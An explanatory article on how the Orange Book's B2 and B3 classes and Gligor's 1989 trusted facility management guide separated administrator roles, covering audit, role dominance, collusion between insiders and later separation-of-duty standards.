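# Separation of Administrator Roles in B2 and B3 Secure Systems

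## What were B2 and B3 systems, and why limit their administrators?

B2 and B3 systems were computer systems with the third-highest and second-highest security ratings in a US Department of Defense scheme. The department set out the rules in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (TCSEC), commonly called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. It issued the book in August 1983 and made it a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. Most of the book covers what ordinary users of a shared machine may read and write, but from class B2 upwards it also limits the people who run the machine.

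### The Orange Book and its classes

The Orange Book addressed a security problem created by time-sharing. By the late 1960s, many people at separate terminals could use one mainframe at once, and the armed services had both classified and unclassified work to run on such machines. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for instance, ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service, but its aircraft and crews sometimes flew classified missions. By 1970 the command wanted to handle both on the same mainframes, with uncleared staff logged in. The Department of Defense (1985) traces its efforts to a task force that began meeting in October 1967 and reported in February 1970 on how to protect classified information in these systems. The government funded much of the research and prototyping that followed. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the government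 then switched from paying for secure systems to evaluating products that companies already sold.

The Orange Book served that second approach. The department's buyers could use it to judge how far to trust a machine with classified data, manufacturers could use it to learn what to build, and purchasing offices could write its requirements into contracts. It dealt mainly with disclosure, meaning the wrong person reading something.

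The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria had seven classes, grouped into four divisions from D (lowest) to A (highest). Each class kept the requirements of the one below and added to them.

| Class | Name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing; the system failed to meet any higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can keep others out of their own files |
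| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual accountability, through logins and audit |
| B1 | Labelled security protection | Sensitivity labels, with access rules based on them |
| B2 | Structured protection | Labels on everything users can reach, a formal model of the policy, separate operator and administrator functions |
| B3 | Security domains | A protection mechanism small enough to analyse and test, a distinct security administrator |
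| A1 | Verified design | No new features over B3, but formal specification and verification of the design |

Systems in the lower classes earned their ratings mostly through testing. For the higher classes, evaluators put more weight on how the designers had built the system, because an operating system is too complicated to test exhaustively. Schaefer, one of the book's architects, notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes applied explicitly to standalone computers.

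An evaluated product was a commercial system that had undergone this examination and received a rating. The vendor asked the department's Computer Security Center for an evaluation and supplied design documents, source code and access to its engineers. For a system in division B, at least three evaluators spent two to four months testing. They reran the vendor's tests and devised at least fifteen of their own to try to defeat the protections. The Center then published a report and put the product on its Evaluated Products List. It shared details of any vulnerabilities only with the vendor and, on a need-to-know basis, within the US government.

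The Department of Defense evaluated products separately from approving particular installations, so a rating alone did not give a site permission to use a machine. Approval had to take account of the installation's users, data, physical security and staff vetting. A B3 rating meant that the machine could hold its administrators to distinct roles, but each site decided whether to give every role to the same person.

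### Four protections

The *trusted computing base* (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that a system relies on to enforce its security policy. It includes the code that checks whether a user may open a file but not a word processor, so a bug in the word processor should never expose a file that its user had no right to open. On a general-purpose machine, the TCB includes key parts of the operating system and may include all of it. The Department of Defense wanted the TCB to be as simple as possible because every addition makes it harder to be confident that the checks always work.

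*Mandatory access control* means that the system decides access by comparing labels on data with the clearances of users, and ordinary users cannot override the result. It contrasts with discretionary control, under which the owner of a file chooses who may see it. A label has two parts, a level such as Secret and a set of categories such as particular projects. A program working for a user carries a label too, which may not exceed the user's clearance. If the program's label is (*L*p, *C*p) and the file's is (*L*f, *C*f), the rules are:

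- the program may read the file only if *L*p ≥ *L*f and *C*f ⊆ *C*p;
- the program may write to the file only if *L*p ≤ *L*f and *C*p ⊆ *C*f.

Leaving categories aside, an analyst working at Secret can read a Confidential memo but cannot write to it, and cannot read a Top Secret report. The restriction on writing is meant to stop Secret material from leaking to a lower level, whether the analyst copies it on purpose or a program does so without being asked.

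An *audit trail* is a set of records used to trace an action to the person responsible. Each entry gives the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. If the analyst tries to open the Top Secret report and the TCB refuses, the trail can show who made the attempt, when, and on which file.

A *trusted path* is a direct connection between a person and the TCB that other software cannot imitate. Suppose a hostile program displays a perfect copy of the login screen and waits for somebody to type a password. If the machine reserves a key that always invokes the TCB, a user who presses that key first will reach the real login prompt. Class B2 requires such a path for logging in, and B3 extends it to other occasions when users must be sure that they are communicating with the TCB, such as when they change security levels.

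### How an administrator gets round the labels

Mandatory access control works by comparing labels, so its decisions are only as reliable as those labels. The Department of Defense acknowledged this when it defined the TCB, stating that correct enforcement depends on both the mechanisms inside the TCB and the "correct input by system administrative personnel" of information such as a user's clearance.

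An administrator with unlimited powers can give the analyst with the Secret clearance access to the Top Secret report in several ways. The administrator can raise the analyst's clearance to Top Secret, after which the TCB compares the two labels and correctly allows access under its own rules. The administrator can also relabel the report as Secret, which opens it to the analyst and probably to many other people. Or the administrator can install an altered kernel, the core of the operating system where the checks take place, that skips the comparison for this one account. Inspecting the labels would not reveal this last change, because every label on the machine would stay the same.

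The labels restrict everyone except the person who controls them. The Orange Book recognises this in its rationale, which requires the system to ensure that nobody can change designations arbitrarily and that information moves to a lower designation only when someone has authorised the downgrade.

Designers could not abolish these powers, because people gain and lose clearances, documents stop being sensitive, and kernels need repair. The mathematical model behind the labels, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s, allows for "trusted subjects", programs exempt from the rule against writing downwards. Administrative work needs such exemptions in practice, according to *A Guide to Understanding Trusted Facility Management* (Gligor, 1989), which the National Computer Security Center issued to explain the Orange Book's rules on administrators. Virgil Gligor of the University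 of Maryland was its main author, and the US standards agency, NIST (1985), catalogues it as the "Brown Book" under the Orange Book's date. Accounting, audit and some operator programs must read and write files at every level, so if they use the system's ordinary access controls, they must bypass the mandatory ones at least occasionally.

An audit trail is not a sufficient safeguard if the administrator being audited also controls it. Gligor gives the example of a security administrator who misuses the role and then uses the audit functions to erase the evidence.

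The military did try to appoint trustworthy administrators. The guide requires administrative users to hold clearances for the most highly classified data on the machine. It even exempts their functions from the search for covert channels (hidden ways of passing information out), partly because screening should already have selected people who will not leak. But screening for loyalty and discretion is of little use against a mistyped label, or against a program that does more than the person running it knows.

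### Least privilege and separation of privilege

The principles designers applied to the problem predate the Orange Book. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, offering them more as warnings than as absolute rules. Two of them matter most for administrators.

*Least privilege* holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for it chiefly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also makes suspected misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold the privilege in question. For example, an operator who runs backups needs to copy files but not alter them, so Gligor recommends that the operator not have the power to modify file contents for that purpose. A mistake may then spoil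 the copy but not the original.

*Separation of privilege* is the principle that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people each give the correct command.

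Gligor's guide uses both terms and cites the 1975 paper for them, but the meaning of separation of privilege has shifted. The guide's glossary defines it as dividing functions so that malicious or faulty code in one cannot affect the code or data of another. Under the 1975 meaning, downgrading a Top Secret report could require two people to agree, whereas under the guide's 1989 definition one administrator may still downgrade it alone, as long as a fault in, for example, the accounting software cannot affect the file where the labels are kept. This difference greatly affects how much protection one should expect separate roles to provide against a dishonest insider.

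Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that whoever is at the top of a permission hierarchy can grant themselves access to anything below, and that the hierarchy itself contains no check on abuse. They discussed a remedy called a prescript, a rule that someone must follow before access is allowed and that leaves room for human judgement. For example, the system might log the name of whoever makes a change, delay the change for a day, or wait until a second person requests the same change. They thought that systems existing or proposed at the time had not developed the idea very far.

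### Three weaknesses and three kinds of administrator

Gligor lists three weaknesses that affect all administrative roles to some degree.

The first danger is unauthorised change to the system's hardware or software configuration, which can happen at any stage of the system's life. A programmer might leave a trap door, a concealed way past the protections, in the code before delivery, or a technician might connect a device that the configuration records do not show.

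The second is penetration of an administrative role, in which an ordinary user or an administrator from another role gains access to a role that is not theirs. Gligor blames weak mechanisms for checking identity, protecting the TCB, or separating the roles.

The last category is misuse of authority by people who hold it legitimately. The guide includes both careless and deliberate misuse, and warns that either can cause extensive damage because it can break the security of the TCB as well as that of individual users.

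The grouping makes sense when assessing damage, because a report that an administrator mislabels by accident is as exposed as one mislabelled for money. But it helps to consider what the administrator knew and intended when choosing a defence.

The easiest case is an honest administrator who makes a mistake. Suppose an operator means to change the level of a printer but enters a command that would change a user's clearance. If the operator's role lacks that privilege, the command fails harmlessly. Narrow roles give less protection against mistakes within the role. If a security administrator types the wrong clearance, the system will accept it because that administrator is authorized to set clearances.

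An administrator who unknowingly runs hostile code is a harder case, and the one that most concerned the designers. A Trojan horse is a program with a useful function and a hidden one that exploits the authority of whoever runs it. The Department of Defense gives the example of a program that makes a "blind copy" of a sensitive file for the program's author. Mandatory access control largely contains such a program when an ordinary user runs it, because the hidden code works under the user's label and cannot write Secret data into a Confidential file. When an administrator runs it with an exemption from that rule, the hidden code has the exemption too. Gligor states that any code executed with operator or administrator privileges can change the data on which enforcement depends, and that the primary purpose of separating the two functions is to limit such damage. His guide therefore calls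 for administrators to run only trusted code while in their roles. One way to do this is to give each administrator a second, ordinary account for everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier thought that borrowed programs were a stronger reason for controls of this kind than malicious insubordination.

The guide describes noticeably less protection against a malicious administrator. Role separation gives "some protection" by limiting the harm to the privileges of the role, and auditing gives some more. Confinement to a role is useful because an operator who turns hostile cannot rewrite clearances. But a security administrator whose duties include downgrading files could downgrade the wrong one on purpose. This person has logged in properly, holds the right role and uses only trusted code, so only the choice of file distinguishes the transaction from normal work. The TCB will carry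 it out and leave an entry in the audit trail, which helps only if somebody else reads it and the administrator cannot remove it first.

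## What did the Orange Book require of administrators?

The Orange Book's rules on administrators appear under the heading "trusted facility management", which covers how a system separates and controls its administrative roles, functions, privileges and databases. The section has only four sentences, and none applies below class B2. The Department of Defense's *Requirement Directory*, an appendix that traces each requirement through the classes, lists "NR" (no requirement) for C1, C2 and B1. The vendor of a B1 system could therefore leave every administrative power in a single account, even though the system had to enforce labels on its ordinary users.

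### One sentence at B2

Class B2 introduces the requirement that the TCB "shall support separate operator and administrator functions." The functions are not listed there, but Gligor listed them in the 1989 guide. The administrator sets users' clearances, installs and maintains the TCB, and decides what to audit. The operator starts and shuts down the machine, mounts disks and tapes, handles printed output, and recovers files after a crash.

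Some tasks involve both the administrator and the operator. For example, the administrator might allow a tape drive to run at either Confidential or Secret. The operator can then switch it between those two levels but cannot set it to Top Secret. Both roles also need to read the file that holds users' security profiles, but only the administrator can write to it.

In Gligor's account, a B2 administrator can log in as an operator and do the operator's work, but an operator cannot reach anything reserved for the administrator. This one-way separation protects the administrator's powers from operators and the programs they run, but it does not divide those powers.

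### Three more sentences at B3

Class B3 keeps the B2 sentence and adds three about the security administrator, the role that sets clearances, labels and other security attributes.

The vendor first had to work out what the role involved: "The functions performed in the role of a security administrator shall be identified." This meant dividing the administrator's work, which B2 treats as a single block, into security functions and everything else. Gligor counts a function as security-relevant if the system uses it to carry out its security and accountability policies. Changing a clearance qualifies, but producing users' bills does not. A B2 system could include the billing program in the TCB, where a flaw in it should at worst deny people service, but a B3 vendor had to take it out because another B3 rule excludes code that is not critical to protection.

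Administrative staff could then use the security functions only "after taking a distinct auditable action to assume the security administrator role". The wording does not specify the action, so a special command or a separate login might do. Either way, someone doing routine work cannot change labels, and the audit trail can show when a person assumed the role. "Auditable" means only that the system can record the event. Gligor's guide is stricter and says that at B3 the system must audit all actions of security administrators and secure operators (operators doing security-relevant work).

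Under the remaining B3 sentence, non-security functions available in the security administrator role must be "limited strictly to those essential to performing the security role effectively". An editor is allowed, for example, because a security administrator needs one to update the clearance file. The role must exclude mail programs and games, which leaves fewer places where a Trojan horse could run with the power to change labels.

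Class A1, which is distinguished by formal proof, repeats the four sentences without change. A vendor had to prove that its security model was sound, but did not have to prove anything comparable about the administrator roles that set the labels. Gligor explains that the requirement for a formal model did not apply directly to trusted facility management because in 1989 nobody had a generally acceptable formal model of it. A1 does add trusted distribution, which requires procedures for checking that the TCB code sent to a customer exactly matches the master copy. These checks should expose a kernel altered on its way to the site, but not one that a system programmer alters after it arrives.

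### Rules from other parts of the book

Several requirements that the Department of Defense filed under other headings also bear on administrators, and some of them start well below B2.

| Requirement | Enters at | What it means for administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Facility Manual | C1 | The vendor must warn them which functions and privileges need control |
| Audit | C2 | The system can record what operators, administrators and security officers do |
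| Individual identification | C2 | The system can tie each recorded action to one person |
| Trusted path | B2, extended at B3 | They can be sure of reaching the real TCB, at first only when logging in |
| Configuration management | B2 | The developer must control changes to the TCB and have tools to compare a new version with the old |
| Alarm | B3 | The system alerts the security administrator to signs of an imminent violation |
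| Trusted recovery | B3 | The system can restart after a failure without compromising its protections |

Auditing administrators' actions depends on identifying them individually. If three operators on different shifts share one password, the audit trail can show that an operator mounted a tape but not which of the three did it. Gligor therefore says the system must identify administrative users as individuals even when they hold the same role. However, the audit requirement lets the system administrator choose whose actions to record, and it does not stop administrators from leaving out their own accounts.

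A false login screen is more dangerous when it captures an administrator's password, because that password gives more access. According to Gligor, the trusted path at B3 must connect administrators to the commands of their own role, and nothing must be able to come between them. A vendor could achieve this with dedicated consoles that the TCB distinguishes from all other terminals, but this depends on the wiring. The National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals* (1992) warns that swapping the lines of a console and a user terminal can lose the trusted path.

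A vendor writes the Trusted Facility Manual to tell administrators how to install and run the system securely. Its required contents grow with the class. At C2 it must explain how to examine and maintain the audit files, at B2 how to rebuild the TCB from source code, and at B3 how to start the system securely and resume after an interruption. From B1, the manual must also describe the security functions of operators and administrators, one class before the system must separate those functions.

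The National Computer Security Center thought these manuals very important, because administrators who lack skill, care or interest can run a secure system insecurely even if all its ordinary users behave well. It recommended that vendors include examples of misuse and its consequences. It acknowledged that a manual can counter misuse that comes from not knowing how to use the system properly, but not deliberate misuse.

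The B3 alarm goes further than an audit trail because it is meant to work during an attack. The TCB must monitor events that may indicate an imminent violation, either singly or as they accumulate, typically a run of failed logins. Once the number of failures passes a threshold, the system must notify the security administrator immediately, and if the attempts continue, it must take the "least disruptive action" that will end them. This is a sensible defence against an outsider guessing passwords, but a much weaker one against a dishonest security administrator, who may be the person receiving the alarm.

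### Why separate the functions at all?

The Orange Book's four sentences on the separation give no reason for it. According to Gligor, the B2 rule is chiefly meant to keep untrusted code away from administrative privileges, and the B3 rule has much the same purpose. He lists protection against malicious administrators last among the benefits, after limiting the effects of administrators' errors and of incorrect code in the administrative programs.

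Separating the functions also reduces the number of people a site must trust as much as its administrators. If operators could use administrators' commands, every operator would need that much trust. Separation also limits the damage if an outsider breaks into an operator's account.

The B3 wording fits this explanation fairly well. Taking the mail program out of the security administrator's role stops a Trojan horse hidden in that program, but not a dishonest administrator, who already has the command for downgrading a file. The rule requiring a distinct action helps against both, because it keeps dangerous privileges away from everyday programs and leaves a record that might deter an insider.

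Gligor's interpretation goes further than the B2 sentence, which does not mention code. He writes that whatever method of separation a vendor chooses must be shown to restrict operators and administrators from executing untrusted code. Vendors could reasonably have asked whether this was a new requirement. According to its preface, the guide's recommendations add no requirements to the Orange Book, which is the only standard for evaluation. But the preface reserves "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and this passage uses "must".

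### What the Orange Book did not require

The most serious omission from the Orange Book's requirements was a separate auditor. A vendor could give one role the power to change clearances and manage the audit trail and still earn a B3 or even an A1 rating. Gligor thought this "obviously undesirable", because a single unaccountable role would then be responsible for the whole security function. He recommended splitting the administrator's duties into narrower roles, including an auditor, but confirmed that the Orange Book did not require it.

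The Orange Book did not require the roles to belong to different people. Its B2 rule says that the TCB shall "support" separate functions, which is a requirement for the product rather than for the site that runs it. Gligor leaves the assignment of people to each installation's managers, reasoning that they know their staff's skills and how far to trust them. That is practical for a small site with one or two qualified people. But if one person holds every role, the separation protects only against mistakes and hostile code, because a dishonest person can change roles to get the power they need.

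None of the four sentences includes a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people for a sensitive action. Gligor suggests it as an option for system programmers, who install and repair the TCB. A site could set up the login procedure so that one system programmer cannot log in unless another is logging in too. He suggests this only for some environments and does not extend it to the security administrator, who can downgrade files.

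Finally, the evaluators did not vet anyone. Gligor places personnel security and the physical security of the equipment outside the scope of an Orange Book evaluation. The National Computer Security Center likewise says that background checks and the procedures for assigning people to roles generally fall outside the manual. The Department of Defense discussed the people who design a system only in a short section on possible classes beyond A1, where it envisioned cleared staff designing the TCB in a trusted facility.

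This left the officials who approved each installation to find out for themselves who held the roles, whether anybody had vetted those people, and whether someone independent read the audit trail.

### What later standards kept

The Common Criteria, the international evaluation standard that replaced the Orange Book, turned rules about roles into optional components. One component requires a product to maintain a stated list of roles and associate users with them. Another adds conditions, such as a rule that no account may be both auditor and administrator. A third closely resembles the B3 rule and requires users to explicitly request to assume a role. Whoever writes a product's security specification chooses among these components, so a certificate alone does not show how finely the product divides administrators' powers.

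NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the US government's current catalogue of safeguards, has a separation of duties control that applies to the organisation running the system. The organisation is to identify which duties need separating and set people's access accordingly. The accompanying discussion lists reducing "malevolent activity without collusion" as one of the aims, and says that staff who administer access control should not also administer audit, which is the division the Orange Book left out.

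SP 800-53 also has a control for least privilege, with several optional additions. One requires people with access to security functions to use a non-privileged account or role for everything else. The B3 rule removed unnecessary functions from the privileged role, whereas NIST requires the person to leave the role before doing ordinary work, but both are meant to limit what runs with high privileges. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, which sets out how the US government's cloud security programme applies these controls, extends the non-privileged account requirement to all security functions. Another addition requires logging every use of a privileged function.

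NIST's biggest advance over the Orange Book is in protecting the audit trail. The Orange Book required the TCB to protect audit data from unauthorised access and from modification, but the data could stay on the machine whose administrators' actions it recorded. NIST gives the option of storing the records on a physically different system, so that somebody who takes over the first machine does not automatically control them. An organisation can also let only some of its privileged users manage logging, give others read-only access, or require two people to approve the deletion of records. NIST suggests rotating the second approver to make collusion harder.

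As written, these controls are stronger than the Orange Book's, but they leave some details for each organisation to fill in. Separation of duties, for instance, applies to "organization-defined duties", so a careless organisation could define very few. The controls also don't apply to every system. The Department of Education's *Access Control Standard* (2023) requires separation of duties and least privilege for its moderate-impact and high-impact systems but not for its low-impact ones. The catalogue's most recent release, which NIST (2025) announced that August, focused on software updates and patches and did not change the sets of controls recommended for each impact level.

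## How did the 1989 guide divide administrative power?

The Orange Book required two administrative roles at B2 and a distinct security administrator at B3. In *A Guide to Understanding Trusted Facility Management* (NCSC-TG-015), Gligor recommended six roles, but a vendor could ignore most of his advice and still earn a rating. He wrote for the manufacturers who would design the roles, the officials who would evaluate them and the sites that would use them, and he cautioned that his examples were not the only acceptable designs.

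He went further than the rules partly to avoid a single unaccountable role and partly because the administrator's duties call for different skills and degrees of trust. The National Computer Security Center later made the same point about skills. It said that installing and maintaining the TCB often takes much more technical knowledge than managing accounts, while a security administrator needs to understand the security policy better than an operator does.

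### The six roles

| Role | Main functions | What it may write | Does the system audit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security administrator | Sets clearances, passwords and group membership; limits the levels at which devices may run; upgrades and downgrades files; responds to alarms | Security profiles for users and for the machine; the security label map; the directory structure; the list of devices and their permitted levels | Yes |
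| Secure operator | Starts and stops the machine; mounts labelled tapes and disks; finds damaged files; backs up the TCB's databases | Device levels, within the security administrator's limits | Yes |
| Operator | Backs up users' volumes; measures performance; adjusts users' resource quotas | Quotas and its own statistics files | Yes |
| Account administrator | Runs the accounting system, sets prices and produces bills | Accounting files | Yes |
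| Auditor | Chooses which events to record; manages and analyses the audit trail | Audit logs, event selections and audit reports | Yes |
| System programmer | Installs, configures and patches the TCB; recovers it after crashes | All TCB files and tables, including the label map and the auditor's files | Not always, and not necessarily in maintenance mode |

The security label map in the table translates between the codes that the machine stores and the labels that people read, such as "Secret".

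Administrative roles share the work of handling a damaged file. After a crash, the secure operator runs a program that looks for file labels inconsistent with those of the surrounding directories and cuts off all access to any file with such a label. The secure operator can therefore lock the file but cannot decide what its label should be. Either the security administrator or the system programmer decides that, depending on how the vendor has designed the system.

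Gligor let the designer decide how to divide several other duties. Either the security administrator or the account administrator may close accounts, and either the auditor or the secure operator may back up the audit log. He also described an optional "analyst", an otherwise ordinary user whom the site trusts to label imported data up to their own clearance.

Besides monitoring the system, the auditor helps limit leaks through covert channels. A program can create such a leak by, for example, varying its use of a shared resource in a pattern that another program can detect. Adding delays or random variation slows the leak. Gligor gave the auditor control of the delays because the Orange Book's guidance on auditing covert channels depends on how fast they can carry data. A careless auditor could therefore speed up a leak as well as fail to notice it.

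Dividing the commands would achieve little if the programs behind them could all write to the same files. If the billing program could change the label map, a bug in it could corrupt the labels even though the account administrator had no command for changing them. Gligor therefore wanted each administrative program to have access only to the files and privileged system calls it needed. The label map is private to the security administrator's role, the audit log to the auditor's, and the accounting files to the account administrator's. The roles have to share other files, such as the list of registered users.

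### Role dominance

Gligor ranked the roles by what he called *role dominance*. One role dominates another if someone in the first role can change the second role's files and user profiles and, if necessary, log in and act in the second role. Those powers cover passwords, group membership, security levels, file ownership and the hours when a person may use the machine.

The system programmer dominates everyone else. Below that role, the hierarchy divides into two branches. The auditor is alone on one. The security administrator heads the other and dominates the secure operator, the account administrator, the analyst and ordinary users, none of whom can control the others. Gligor did not name the ordinary operator in this description, but he put it last in a separate list of roles needing different levels of trust, so it presumably belongs beneath the security administrator too. People who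 share a role do not dominate each other, because each has a separate profile.

A role's dominance indicates how carefully a site should choose who fills it and how much an intruder would gain by taking it over. An intruder who captures a secure operator's account gets that operator's powers, but one who captures a security administrator's account also gets control of every lower role.

The security administrator's power to change passwords also complicates accountability. The administrator could change an operator's password and log in as the operator, and the audit trail would then record the administrator's actions under the operator's name. To discover this, the auditor would have to connect those actions with the earlier password change.

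The auditor's independence is harder to implement than to specify. If auditors' accounts share a database with other users' accounts, a security administrator who can reset passwords can reset an auditor's. Gligor suggested storing audit data at a security level higher than any other on the machine, which only the auditor would be cleared to use. But the security administrator also sets clearances, and so could give others access. A passage on implementation describes a better defence: "restricted groups" whose membership the security administrator cannot modify. Without a similar restriction, the auditor would not be independent. The system programmer, who initialises the TCB's data before any user profiles exist, could appoint the first auditors, but also has power over them.

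### Erasing the record of a downgrade

Suppose a security administrator relabels a Secret file as Confidential so that a colleague without a Secret clearance can copy it, then tries to remove the evidence. Whether the attempt succeeds depends mainly on who controls the audit trail.

If one role combines security administration and audit, the administrator can hide the downgrade before or after making it. The audit commands can turn recording on or off for a particular user, process, security level or object, so the administrator can turn it off for this file beforehand. Afterwards, the administrator can destroy the log or empty it as though it were full. Gligor requires the system to record the use of audit commands too, but those entries go into a log that the same person controls.

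With a separate auditor, the downgrade still succeeds, but the TCB records it, and the administrator has no command for altering the log and cannot write to the log file. Flooding the log with trivial events to push out that entry may also fail, because the system can warn the auditor as the log fills up. If the log does fill, the system may stop activity until the auditor acts. This preserves the evidence but also lets a hostile user halt the machine.

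The auditor may read the surviving entry too late to protect the file, since the colleague can copy the file within minutes and the auditor might not look at the log until the next day. The auditor must also recognise that something is wrong. Downgrading files is part of a security administrator's normal work, and a record of the user, time and file does not show whether anyone approved the change. To check that, the auditor would need something to compare the record with, such as signed requests kept elsewhere. The National Computer Security Center recommended that vendors' manuals suggest how often to review the audit trail and which groups of events might reveal misuse. Such advice would help an auditor find suspicious entries but not establish whether a particular downgrade was justified.

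A system programmer in maintenance mode can change or bypass a file's label without using either role. Gligor allowed vendors to give system programmers the job of repairing damaged labels, so the programmer could replace "Secret" with "Confidential". The programmer could also patch the TCB to ignore the label. If the audit programs are not running, the auditor might later find a file labelled Confidential and no record of the change. The programmer can also alter older audit entries by writing to the auditor's files.

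### Why the system programmer can escape audit

Some of the system programmer's work takes place before the programs and files that the audit trail depends on are installed, so the system cannot record it. The system programmer also repairs the TCB, including the audit programs and the commands that other administrators use. Even when the system does record an action, the record is only as reliable as code that the programmer may have just replaced.

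Gligor recommended confining the role with unlimited power to maintenance mode wherever possible and monitoring it through administrative procedures. Nobody would then hold that power during normal use. This is an improvement over an all-powerful account that administrators use every day, but it relies on people rather than the machine to protect the system during maintenance.

He also advised doing work on the TCB on a separate development machine. If a site had only one machine, it could first remove users' data, especially classified data, by changing the disk packs or overwriting the memory, so that the programmer would have no secrets to steal. A trap door in the new code would still reach the operational system when somebody installed that code.

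Some sites let system programmers only install a finished version of the TCB, while others let them add support for a new device and rebuild the TCB. Gligor wanted strict configuration management wherever programmers could rebuild it, and evidence of it for the official approving the installation to inspect. He warned that any modification, even by an authorised programmer, might invalidate the system's rating. A site that accepts only finished code from the manufacturer reduces its own programmers' powers but has to trust the manufacturer's programmers instead.

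For some environments, he suggested having system programmers check each other's work and not allowing one to log in without another. Checking is the stronger measure because somebody has to read and understand a colleague's patch. The login rule establishes only that a second person has logged in, and that person may be working on something else.

The security administrator provides another check by verifying that the TCB was installed properly and contains no unexpected privileged programs. Having someone outside the programming staff do this is useful, but the administrator relies on checking software that the system programmer maintains. A capable and dishonest programmer might therefore alter that software as well.

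### What happens if administrators collude?

*Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) describes separation of duty as a policy that requires a team of at least *k* users for a sensitive task. A simple way to compare the 1989 arrangements is by *k*, here the smallest number of people who can use their own accounts and powers to downgrade the file and leave no trace.

| Arrangement | *k* |
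|---|---|
| One role combines security administration and audit | 1 |
| Different people hold the two roles, and neither can enter the other | 2 |
| The roles are separate, but one person holds both | 1 |
| A system programmer works alone in maintenance mode | 1 |
| A second system programmer must be logged in and actually checks the work | 2 |

Even in the best case, the guide's normal mode of operation allows two people to downgrade a file without leaving an audit record. The auditor can stop recording changes to the file before the security administrator downgrades it, or delete the entry afterwards. Requiring an accomplice still helps, because the person approached might refuse or report the plan. But the division into six roles does not make collusion difficult to arrange.

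The Clark-Wilson model offers a stricter test. As Ruthberg and Polk recount in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued in 1987 that computer security had favoured secrecy at the expense of integrity, which businesses needed to prevent error and fraud. Under their model, only approved programs may change important data. The system keeps a list of permitted triples, each consisting of a user, a program and the data the program may change for that user. A person who can certify a program's use may not run it.

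Gligor suggested that designers could use this model to guide their administrative roles, but his security administrator fits it rather poorly. In the downgrade example, the triple consists of the administrator, the downgrade command and the file. Whoever authorises this triple should not also run the command. Gligor's security administrator both sets users' security profiles and downgrades files, so the design breaks this rule unless something prevents administrators from giving themselves the necessary permission.

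Clark and Wilson set out further restrictions on privileged users in a follow-up paper that Ruthberg and Polk published. A person who adds new users should not be able to change their access rules, and a systems programmer who develops software should not be able to install it. Gligor's security administrator both adds users and changes their access rules, and Gligor acknowledged that at some sites the system programmer modifies, rebuilds and installs the TCB.

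In the same paper, Clark and Wilson wrote that separation works best when people have substantially different motives and perspectives. They ranked a nuclear missile launch, in which two people perform the same act, among the weakest forms, although Saltzer and Schroeder had used nuclear weapons as an example of a lock with two keys. Separation is stronger when an accounting clerk starts a transfer and a treasury supervisor releases it. By this standard, an auditor who reports to a different manager checks a security administrator fairly well, while two system programmers who share an office and a manager check each other less well.

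Sites can also make accomplices harder to choose. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) reports that Clark and Wilson suggested picking the people for an operation at random, so that conspirators would work together only by chance. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland) describes a commercial device with a similar protection, the RGL250, a hand-held unit that generated codes to authenticate payment instructions. It recognised up to twelve authorising officers in two teams. Each day, managers activated one or two officers from each team, and every instruction needed approval from both teams. Several thousand units were in use by 1990, although the device did not meet even the Orange Book's C1 requirements. A small computer centre with one auditor could not rotate its staff in this way.

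### One person holding several roles

Each site's managers decide who holds the roles, so one person may end up with several. Researchers distinguish two kinds of rule for limiting these combinations. *Static separation of duty* prevents a person from belonging to two particular roles. *Dynamic separation of duty* lets a person belong to both but restricts how that person uses them.

The simplest dynamic rule prevents a person from acting as security administrator and auditor at the same time. It would barely protect the audit trail, because the person could downgrade a file as security administrator, log out, log back in as auditor and delete the record of the downgrade.

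Nash and Poland proposed a more selective rule called object-based separation. A user may perform a transaction on an item only if they have performed no other transaction on that item. In a purchasing department, for example, an officer might enter one invoice and verify another but could not do both to the same invoice. This rule would suit downgrades because one security administrator could request the change and any other could approve it. On its own, the rule would not protect the audit entry, because the file and the log are different objects.

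Simon and Zurko describe a history-based version that could cover both. It prevents anyone from performing every step of a task on the same object or collection of objects. If a designer treated the file and its audit entries as a single collection, the system would stop whoever downgraded the file from deleting the record.

For the auditor, however, a static rule is simpler and probably better, since the review of an audit trail can usually wait when the auditor is away. Simon and Zurko call static separation unrealistic because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles, but that argument is more persuasive for clerks and supervisors who cover for each other at lunchtime. The static rule does need to account for job changes. A security administrator who downgrades a file on Friday and becomes the auditor on Monday never holds both roles at once but can still erase the record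 of the downgrade.

Role dominance creates another problem. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, warns that hierarchical roles would be extremely dangerous without dynamic separation. In his example, a supervisor can stand in for a clerk and prepare a payment voucher, but must not then approve that voucher as supervisor. The 1989 hierarchy has the same weakness, because the security administrator can act as a secure operator. If a site has the secure operator back up the audit log, the security administrator may be able to reach the backup, which would then not be an independent copy.

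Sandhu proposed attaching a short list of required steps to each voucher. A clerk prepares the voucher, a supervisor approves it and a clerk issues the cheque. As each step takes place, the system replaces the role on the list with the person's name, and it refuses anyone already named there. Clark and Wilson had thought dynamic separation difficult, partly because the system would have to track every sequence in progress, so they left it optional in their proposed evaluation criteria. Sandhu was surprised and argued that it was not terribly difficult. His method works most easily for items such as vouchers, which go through only a few steps. An account may have hundreds of entries, so the system cannot keep the account's whole history in a small fixed space.

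Nash and Poland examined proposals that used the Orange Book's labels to represent users' roles. Such a label could show that purchasing officers may enter and verify invoices, but not that a particular officer had entered a given invoice. The system needed an additional mechanism to keep track of individuals.

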